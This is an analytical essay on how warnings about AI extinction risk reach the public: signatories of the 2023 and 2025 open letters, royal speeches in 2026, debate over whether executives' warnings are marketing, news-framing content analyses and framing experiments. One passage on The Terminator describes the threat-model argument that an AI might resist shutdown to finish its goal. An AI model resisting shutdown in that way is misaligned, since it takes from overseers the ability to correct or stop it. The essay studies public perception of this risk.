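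Muehlhauser also thought the press had misunderstood the argument, which did not depend on human-level AI coming soon or on a malicious machine. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted research to begin early because they thought the work would take decades. He conceded that these points did not prove the risk was serious, since the technical problem might be easier than it looked, or governments might solve it together as they had with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

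In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed what prestigious AI researchers, such as full professors with many highly cited papers, had said about AI risk. He included only those who had made several strong statements. According to Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, he found the views of the worried and the sceptical surprisingly close. Sceptics said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic, but that a few bright people should start on the problem. The worried group said much the same with the emphasis reversed. Alexander sympathised with the worried side and chose whom to include, so his review is not a survey. But an open letter from January 2015 supports his finding. It called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and its signatories included Hawking, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

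Galanos is therefore right that outsiders dominated the headlines, but they did not invent the idea. A minority of specialists shared their concern, and a larger number thought the question deserved some research. Hawking's fame determined how many people heard the warning, and it probably also made the danger seem closer than most of those specialists believed.

Expertise outside AI is also relevant. Price complains that well-qualified commentators on AI often forget how improbable a disaster must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An engineer may understand neural networks better than Hawking did and still be no better at deciding how much risk society should accept.

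### Three statements

By 2023 the outsiders had company. Three public statements asked for different things, and partly for that reason attracted different people.

| Statement | What it asked for | AI researchers who signed | Company leaders who signed | Other well-known names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell | Musk | Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari |
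| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | None of the heads of the leading US laboratories | Prince Harry and Meghan, Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon |

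The Future of Life Institute published the March letter, which warned that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It said that governments should step in if companies would not pause voluntarily. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Pranksters added false names in the first days, including LeCun's, and he had to announce that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their criticism of large language models replied that the letter focused on imagined future systems while companies were already doing harm.

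A person could therefore reject the letter because they thought the danger was imaginary, or because they thought it was much worse than the letter implied. In May, the Center for AI Safety avoided most of these arguments by publishing a single sentence, which asked the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a "global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 50%. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. The list shows that concern had become respectable among leading specialists, but not that they agreed on how large the risk was or what to do about it.

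LeCun answered that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make such a system safe before anyone had a basic design for AI even as clever as a dog. The May signatories could reply that safety research might take longer than designing the system. The dispute was now between people who had shared a prize for the same work, so Galanos's complaint about expertise borrowed from other fields no longer applied to the most prominent people in it.

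The October 2025 statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". More than 100,000 people signed. Russell said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers thought it might cause extinction. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into law. The signatories included people who disagree about nearly everything else, such as Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex. This range may help in a country where voters take cues from politicians they like, since it makes the issue harder to assign to one party, but it doesn't strengthen the scientific case.

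Politicians treated the lists of signatories themselves as evidence. Bareis and colleagues describe how Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the May sentence in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker said it would be mad to ignore the danger because people "who have won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards" were warning of it. The speaker then named Altman and Hinton from the May list and Musk and Wozniak from the March one; of these four, only Hinton is an AI researcher.

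This looks like a large change from 2018, when a Lords committee heard about superintelligence and chose to concentrate on more ordinary risks. The specialists who signed statements in the meantime may have contributed, but so may the release of ChatGPT, which let members of parliament talk to the technology themselves. The record does not show how much each contributed.

### The King and the Duke of Sussex

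On 17 September 2026 King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. They came from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026). LBC's *King Charles warns of 'existential dangers' of AI* quotes much of his speech. He praised AI's uses in medicine and then spoke of the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", which is a fear of human misuse. He also asked for sufficient means of control "before it is all too late" and hoped that people would not lose control of their destiny, or their souls, which sounds more like a fear of the machines. He never said that AI would cause extinction or how likely extinction was.

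The King based his concern on increasing warnings from "those who have created these technologies", and did not claim to know the subject himself. Prince Harry made a similar argument that month in a speech to the Clinton Global Initiative in New York. LBC's *Harry in New York as he issues warning over protecting children* reports that he spoke mostly about chatbots that win children's trust, and about lawsuits alleging that such chatbots had contributed to teenagers' deaths. He wanted AI development to slow down, and said that even the people building the systems were warning about capability outrunning safety and human control.

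Hawking had lent his reputation to an argument he had thought about and partly written. The two royals passed on a warning from people who knew more than they did, which is a more modest use of fame and arguably a more defensible one. But it makes the number of warnings misleading. A person who hears an Anthropic researcher, then the King, then the Duke may feel that three people have independently reached the same conclusion, when the King and the Duke are largely relying on people like the researcher.

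Audiences can also read more into a celebrity's remarks than the celebrity said. Scripps News' *Prince Harry calls AI the ‘ultimate sycophant,’ urging slowdown to protect kids* mentions, in its second paragraph, an Anthropic worker's estimate that the chance of extinction within ten years is more than 10%. A hurried reader could easily think Prince Harry was talking about extinction.

### Whether company leaders' warnings are marketing

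The King worried about AI because its creators were worried, so it matters whether those creators mean what they say. An executive who says that a product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may please investors. Strict rules might also suit a large company, because it can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small rival cannot. spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) calls the warnings self-serving, argues that their real purpose is to lock in the advantages of the existing technology giants, and considers it "almost irrelevant" whether the experts believe what they say.

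Several facts support the charge. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, and *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI law. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter asking other companies to pause. It is also suggestive that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which committed them to nothing specific, but neither of the statements that would have stopped their work.

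Galanos suggests how frightening people might help sell AI. Marketing researchers have found that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product, because people learn that it exists. AI was fairly obscure in 2014, and the gloomy headlines may have helped make it fashionable. Galanos does not claim that anybody planned this. Musk said at the time, though it is impossible to check, that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them and not to make money.

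The charge of commercial self-interest fits some warnings poorly. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before OpenAI was founded and years before it had anything to sell. Hawking never had an AI product. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 before speaking freely, and said he had not signed the March letter because he did not want to criticise the company while it employed him. His case suggests that a job in the industry can also discourage people from giving warnings.

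There is also some evidence that the warnings put customers off. In September 2026 the polling firm Opinium asked British adults about the recent coverage. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, as did about a third of those aged 18 to 34. Most of them had only cut down, and people can't reliably judge whether or why they changed a habit. But if the warnings are meant to attract users, the results are poor. This fits the marketing research, since publicity about a danger can do little to raise awareness of a product that nearly everyone already knows. The poll cannot show whether the warnings impressed investors.

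*Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* argues that the public should take Silicon Valley's warnings seriously, partly because several companies openly say they intend to build superintelligence. These plans make the subject more pressing, but they are not evidence that the warnings are sincere.

Most likely, many company leaders believe the risk is real and also prefer ways of talking about it that have few downsides for them. Self-interest is a good reason to give an executive's word less weight, but not to reject the argument, which Russell and others make without having a company to protect. It would be equally wrong to assume that an executive's warning goes against the company's interest, because nobody knows whether it hurts the company more by driving away customers than it helps by bringing in investment and influence.

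### Testing the messenger

None of this shows that people believe a warning because of who gives it. To test this, a researcher could show the same warning to randomly assigned groups, telling one that it came from Hinton, another that it came from Altman, a third that it came from King Charles, and a fourth nothing about its source. Any difference in the groups' answers afterwards would be due to the name. Opinium's poll could not separate the effects of the messengers, since its respondents had heard from all of them in the same few weeks.

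*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. They heard the case for extinction risk in a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe, assuming AI development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

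Those who knew little about the subject changed their answers most, with 60% giving a higher figure afterwards and none giving a lower one. Among self-described experts, 20% gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one. Newcomers may have relied on the speaker's authority while experts did not, or newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time. The survey does not show which explanation is right, because everyone attended the same event and there was no comparison group.

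A classic experiment on other topics suggests how a famous name might affect responses to AI warnings. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported giving students articles on several disputed questions, including whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students believed that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same article came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the articles changed more opinions when students trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because students remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with its source. If warnings about AI work the same way, a famous name would matter most in the first days after a warning, when journalists are deciding whether to cover it.

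## How news organisations select and frame the warnings

A famous name may matter most in the first days after a warning, when journalists decide how much of it the public hears. A reporter decides whether the warning is news and whom to ask for a response, and an editor writes the headline and chooses a photograph. Any of these choices can change the message without making the article false.

### From statement to story

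Extinction is hard for newsrooms to cover because it hasn't happened, and most AI news starts with an event, often at a company. Nieman Lab cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* ran between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety per cent focused on the present, and only five were entirely about the future. A possible disaster years away gets covered when somebody signs a letter, resigns or publishes a survey, which gives the reporter a date, a name and a quotation.

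Reporters often turn to the same people for comment. An earlier study of 30 years of British and American coverage found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries. In the 2018 British study, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

An article's tone correlates with whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles quoting only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles quoting nobody with such a stake. The subject may explain part of the difference, since reporters will call the product's maker about a launch and a critic about a scandal. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

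Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, complains in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters seldom mention who pays for the groups behind the extinction warnings. Three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, financed many of them. It would help readers to know this, and equally to be reminded that a company scientist who calls the fear silly has a salary at stake.

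Headlines tend to report the fear in these warnings but omit the qualifications. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) quotes the *Fortune* headline "We Should be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is". In an interview with the same magazine, Musk said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and that he expected great benefits from it.

### Pandora's box and social progress

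Researchers who study this coverage usually look for two frames. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve life. The "Pandora's box" frame, also known as Frankenstein's monster or runaway science, presents it as something that will escape control or cause a catastrophe. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each from 2020. CBS News described "doctors and hi-tech wizards" using AI against the coronavirus, and *The New York Times* raised the prospect of a "malevolent artificial intelligence gone amok".

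An article can contain both frames or neither. The Pandora's box frame is much broader than extinction and also covers job losses and invasion of privacy. Other frames favour neither side. For instance, a story about who should control AI might support more public money for military research or a ban on facial recognition by the police.

Before ChatGPT, most counts found that favourable coverage was ahead:

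- **2018:** In a sample of 64 stories from three newspapers and a cable news network, Obozintsev found that these two frames were the most common and that most stories were positive.
- **March to October 2020:** Brewer and colleagues found social progress in 55% of coverage and Pandora's box in 33%.
- **July 2021 to June 2022:** Vicsek and colleagues found that 46% of articles mainly stressed benefits and 37% mainly stressed costs. The business-minded *Wall Street Journal* supplied nearly half the articles and was by far the most favourable. At the *Post*, half the articles mainly stressed costs.

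A review of 30 published studies, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, also found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of the 208 articles they studied mentioned a threat to humanity, and that the most common complaint about AI was that it did not work very well.

### What changed after ChatGPT

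*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a person giving a warning.

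Sentences involving danger, crime, weapons or deception appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. The number of articles containing such sentences rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mainly because the sites' average output grew from 132 articles a month to 842. Warnings also tripled as a share of all the situations the software identified.

The software could not distinguish sentences in which AI caused the danger from those in which it prevented it, so two people each read 200 of these sentences from each period. Both judged AI to be the source of danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch and about two-thirds after it. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, abuse and exam cheating. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences, but a vague reference to "the dangers of AI" need not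 mean extinction. The study period ended in May 2023, too early to capture much of the reaction to the CAIS statement.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted coverage of extinction more directly. It used English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, listed and categorised the harms in each article, finding at least one in 16,312 articles.

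| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The researchers had started with 42,853 articles about AI, so existential risk came up in fewer than three in every hundred. That figure is approximate because the model made a fair number of sorting errors, and paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading almost three-quarters of the articles they had found. They also counted an article with one sentence on extinction the same as one entirely about it. The share may have been far higher in the weeks after a major warning than its average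 over nearly three years.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at American coverage of unsafe or faulty AI systems. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about present weaknesses, such as chatbot guardrails that break easily. The researchers support this contrast with examples rather than a count.

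Smaller studies mostly agree that extinction remained a minor theme. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most Swedish opinion articles did not make risk a central argument, and that articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023. The study found that reporters treated AI as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. They often compared AI with nuclear weapons, and this comparison can make readers think of catastrophe even when the article is about something else.

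News coverage of AI included more concerns after 2022, mostly about harms other than extinction. It may not have become negative overall, since Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint in which positive coverage still dominated. These counts all end by October 2024, so they do not cover the 2025 superintelligence statement or the September 2026 warnings.

### One survey, many headlines

When AI Impacts published its survey of 2,778 researchers in January 2024, most reporters chose the same number from it, a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American noted later that month that the headlines were all variations on this figure, but they gave quite different impressions.

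Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* stated the 5% figure without qualification. *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), from the local television station FOX 9, presented it as a minimum. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* tied the risk to superintelligence and used the more sceptical word "claim". IT Brew (2024) began with "Phew" and asked whether 5% was good or bad. Business Insider reported that most researchers thought extinction was possible but not very likely. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* added that 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

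Several outlets got the statistics wrong:

| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | The median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control |
| Business Insider | Almost 58% of researchers put the chance at around 5% | 58% put it at 5% or more |
| The Independent | 48% of participants saw a 5% chance | 48% of the optimists saw at least a 5% chance; among all participants it was 58% |
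| IT Brew | An average estimate of 5% | The median was 5%; the means ranged from 9% to 19.4% |

DailyAI correctly reported that 68.3% of researchers were optimists, and that 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The Independent reported both numbers but mistakenly applied the 48% to all researchers.

All four errors understated how worried researchers were, even in articles with alarming headlines. The headlines exaggerated by shortening "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" and by making a wide range of guesses sound like a finding researchers agreed on.

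The Washington Examiner and Business Insider both repeated comments that Katja Grace, who led the survey, had made in an interview in *New Scientist*. The headlines gave the exact percentage, although Grace had said in that interview that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more informative.

The outlets also used different sources to question the figure. Gizmodo quoted the paper's own warning that such forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. Scientific American built its article around four critics (Thomas Dietterich, Tim van Erven, Margaret Mitchell and Weiss-Blatt) and let Grace reply. Its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, stated their complaint as fact. The Decoder presented the survey as evidence of a fragmented field and reported that disinformation was among the threats researchers took most seriously. In a Vox newsletter, Piper (2024)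 concluded that even the most respected researchers disagree and are "radically uncertain" about the future.

The pictures varied as much. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* used a stock image of a ruined city. FOX 9 showed a phone, a paper face and binary code, while Scientific American showed a pen ticking the unhappy face on a feedback form. The ruined city draws attention to the catastrophe, whereas the feedback form emphasises that the story is about a survey.

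AI Impacts also frames its own findings. It has since published the results of its 2024 survey under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which a reporter short of time could use as a ready-made frame.

### Whether editors should cover it at all

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds that media companies benefit from talk of existential risk.

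In *Big bang, low bar*, which was partly a reply, Price starts from the rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Price concludes that the more serious mistake determines which side carries the burden of proof. A hospital emergency room admits many people who are not having heart attacks, because sending one real case home would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be about as serious as a mistake can be, so Price thinks anyone who wants to set the subject aside needs a far stronger case than someone who wants it examined.

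Price compares *Nature*'s editors to the managers behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Price objects that *Nature* dismissed scientists such as Stuart Russell, and questioned their motives, without comparable expertise on the other side, but does not claim that the worried AI researchers are right.

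The comparison is weakest on expertise, because the *Challenger* engineers worked for the company that made the seals and knew how they behaved in the cold, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides. The principle also gives an editor little help in deciding how much space to give the subject. An editor could agree with Price's whole article and still run one story on extinction for every dozen on biased software, which is close to what the content analyses found. But Price does answer *Nature*, which told people in a headline to stop talking about the risk. Price would cover both kinds of risk, since rules for AI have to deal with both. Evidence is needed to settle whether coverage of one takes attention from the other.

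### Two kinds of false balance

Reporters often handle a disputed claim by quoting one person from each side. This creates false balance when nearly all specialists agree, as they do on human-caused climate change, because a lone dissenter gets as much space as the consensus. AI researchers have no consensus on the probability of extinction, so quoting both a sceptic and a worried researcher is reasonable, although the pairing can still mislead.

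Presenting the issue as a debate between two opposing experts can hide what most researchers agree on. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers thought that work on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. Viewers who watched Roman Yampolskiy argue with Yann LeCun about whether humanity was doomed would probably not guess that most researchers shared this view.

News coverage can also suggest a split among researchers that doesn't exist. A viewer who averaged Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero estimates would arrive at about 50%, ten times the median in the survey. Few researchers hold either extreme view. Even many of the optimists allowed for a disaster, and according to DailyAI, 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

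Quoting mostly one side makes it hard for readers to tell how divided experts are. Scientific American quoted four critics of the survey and one of the people who ran it, but no respondent who stood by a high estimate. Zeteo listed nine experts who fear extinction, without indicating how many others would have declined to be on the list.

The UCL survey researchers made a similar complaint in their write-up, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), saying that the wide range of views in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", among them company leaders and self-proclaimed experts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a scheme some scholars use to divide the debate into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of the two, and "effective accelerationism", which favours developing AI as fast as possible. This is better than a two-way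 split, though one person may still believe parts of several narratives. A reporter could avoid most of these problems by adding a sentence on the spread of opinion, for example that half the researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or more and about one in twenty put it at 70% or more.

### Robots from the cinema

Many scholars who study AI dislike popular stories about it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 such scholars in summer 2020, from fields including computing, literature and ethics. The interviewees said positive stories were either far too optimistic or treated AI as magic. In the negative stories they described, AI either surpassed and overpowered humanity or threatened people's safety and livelihoods. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies, all of which profit from attention. They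 wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as cleaning, gardening and care for the elderly, which they thought lost out because they were less sensational.

Chubb and colleagues stress that they recorded what these scholars believed about AI stories and did not study the stories themselves. The scholars' description does not fit the newspapers of the time well, since threats to humanity and grand promises were both rare in the articles that Vicsek and colleagues analysed from a year or two later. The scholars may have been thinking of films or a few memorable headlines.

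Obozintsev found that journalists often mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* when they write about AI. The plot of *The Terminator* is closer than its reputation suggests to the argument of Bostrom and Russell, who worry about a machine that resists shutdown because it has a goal to complete. In the film, a military system called Skynet becomes self-aware, its makers try to switch it off, and it sets out to exterminate humanity so that it can carry out its original instructions. A journalist who mentions the film therefore gives readers a fair picture of one step in the argument, but also a good reason to think of the whole argument as fiction.

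## What framing experiments show about concern

A journalist who mentions Skynet may frighten readers, amuse them or have no effect on them. Counting articles shows only what people could have read, so researchers test the effect by giving people different texts about AI and comparing their answers to the same questions. The texts usually change some answers, but most of the changes are small, and in the largest of these experiments the researchers could no longer detect any about two months later.

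### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, a computer randomly assigns participants to groups. Each group reads a different text, except for a control group, which reads something neutral or nothing at all. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them alike on average in every respect, including age, politics and how worried they were beforehand, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the text.

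Researchers score answers numerically, for instance from 0 for "strongly oppose" to 4 for "strongly support", and measure a text's effect as the gap between two groups' averages. Half a point is a bigger difference on a five-point scale than on an eleven-point one, so to compare studies, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With an effect of 0.2, a random person from the group with the higher average would score above a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect.

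An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large. A trivial effect can be significant if the sample is huge, and a study with a small sample can easily miss a real effect.

An experiment also has to measure concern about extinction to support conclusions about it. Several of these experiments measured support for developing AI or opinions about jobs, and a person can support AI research while fearing extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) instead examines whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries.

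### One sentence and a picture

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the two frames that dominate research on AI coverage. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 US adults a short definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and solving problems, another read a "Pandora's box" sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. In a second random assignment, people saw either no picture or pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or menacing film AIs (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films).

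Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the last answer and averaged the three into an index from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 after the social progress sentence, 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the two frames was significant, with a standardised size of 0.17. The difference of less than a tenth of a point between the Pandora's box sentence, which mentioned the end of humanity, and no sentence could easily be chance.

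The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest (2.22) when people saw the film AIs with the Pandora's box sentence, and highest (2.70) when they saw the virtual assistants with the social progress sentence. This gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with about 120 people, and those groups will differ partly by chance. The pattern is still plausible, since a picture of the Terminator fits a warning better than it fits praise. It suggests that putting a picture of a killer robot above a positive article does little to frighten readers.

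An earlier experiment by Obozintsev found even less effect from framing. In March 2018, 176 students read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises people's emotions. The versions contained the social progress frame, the Pandora's box frame, both or neither. The students answered questions about their feelings towards AI, its safety and its effect on society, including one on how worried they were that it could threaten the existence of the human race.

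The only significant result was that students felt more hopeful and enthusiastic when the article contained both frames. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the praise more believable. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the analysis involved roughly three dozen statistical tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty comes out significant by chance, so one or two significant results would be normal even if the article had no effect.

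Framing may have had other effects that the experiment didn't detect. With about 44 students per version, it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2020 study. The negative version was also about insurers and employers spying on people's moods, which gave students no reason to change their minds about extinction. Many students, whichever version they had read, wrote about machines taking over or *The Terminator* when asked what AI made them think of.

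### A whole article

In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans either a mock news article on the benefits of AI, a mock article on its risks, or, in the control group, only a one-line definition. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, such as health care, jobs, policing and schools. On schools, the favourable article described personalised teaching, while the critical one warned that students might never learn to write.

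Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The critical article lowered their expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. The favourable article raised the same measures by 0.40 and 0.24. The critical article also increased support for federal regulation slightly, by 0.21 points, and agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, by 0.31. The favourable article had no significant effect on either.

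These effects are much larger than those of a single sentence. Support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points between readers of the two articles, about 15% of the scale's range. The two sentences from 2020 produced a difference of 0.18 points on their index, less than 5% of its range. The comparison can't show that the length of the text made the difference, because an article also contains more arguments and opinion may have been easier to change after ChatGPT.

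The researchers may have slightly inflated the results by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hasty members stayed in unless they failed a separate attention check. This made the groups somewhat less alike than they were after random assignment. A more important limit is that the articles combined many arguments, and the researchers did not ask about extinction. The results show that a one-sided article can turn people against AI in general, but not that it can make them fear human extinction.

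### Real news about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about such risks, tested real articles and videos on AI and extinction. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read or watched one item and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% moved AI up their list or added it.

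In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, assigning 50 to each of seven news items. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
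| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Items that raised the estimated probability more did not always raise concern more. The two *Time* articles raised concern equally, although one raised the estimated probability nearly three times as much as the other. The Fox video raised the estimate about as much as *The Economist* did, but raised concern only half as much. With 50 people per item, some of these differences will be due to chance, but the pattern fits the polls in which people treat "likely" and "concerned" as different questions.

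The Observatory noticed that fewer people trusted Fox News than the other outlets and concluded that reputable sources have more influence. That may be true, but the Fox items also had different content. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show the same article under different outlets' names.

Neither study had a control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in estimates came from what participants read or watched. A person who estimates the risk of extinction from AI, watches a video about it and then sees the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to find. Some will raise their answer to be helpful, or because repeating the first one might look inattentive. Others will change it because the question made them think. A control group that watched something unrelated and answered twice would show how much estimates rise anyway. If its average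 had gone from 13.5% to 16.5%, for example, the news items' own effect in the first study would have been 3.8 points instead of 6.8. The studies could also understate the effect, since some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, but participants guessing the study's purpose seems the bigger problem when every item argues for the same conclusion.

Another weakness of the measure of rising awareness is that it counted people who moved AI up their list and ignored those who moved it down. Some people would have counted as more aware even if the items had no effect and they had only answered a little differently the second time.

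*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey, has a stronger version of the same problem. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-authored the paper, which acknowledges that the audience may have felt social pressure to give higher figures. The 20-point rise in the median also exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could move only in jumps. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and six in ten people gave the same answer both times.

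In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, worded in either human terms ("how they think") or mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. The researchers also gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, but they compared only those readers' answers before and after, a weaker design than the one they used to test wording.

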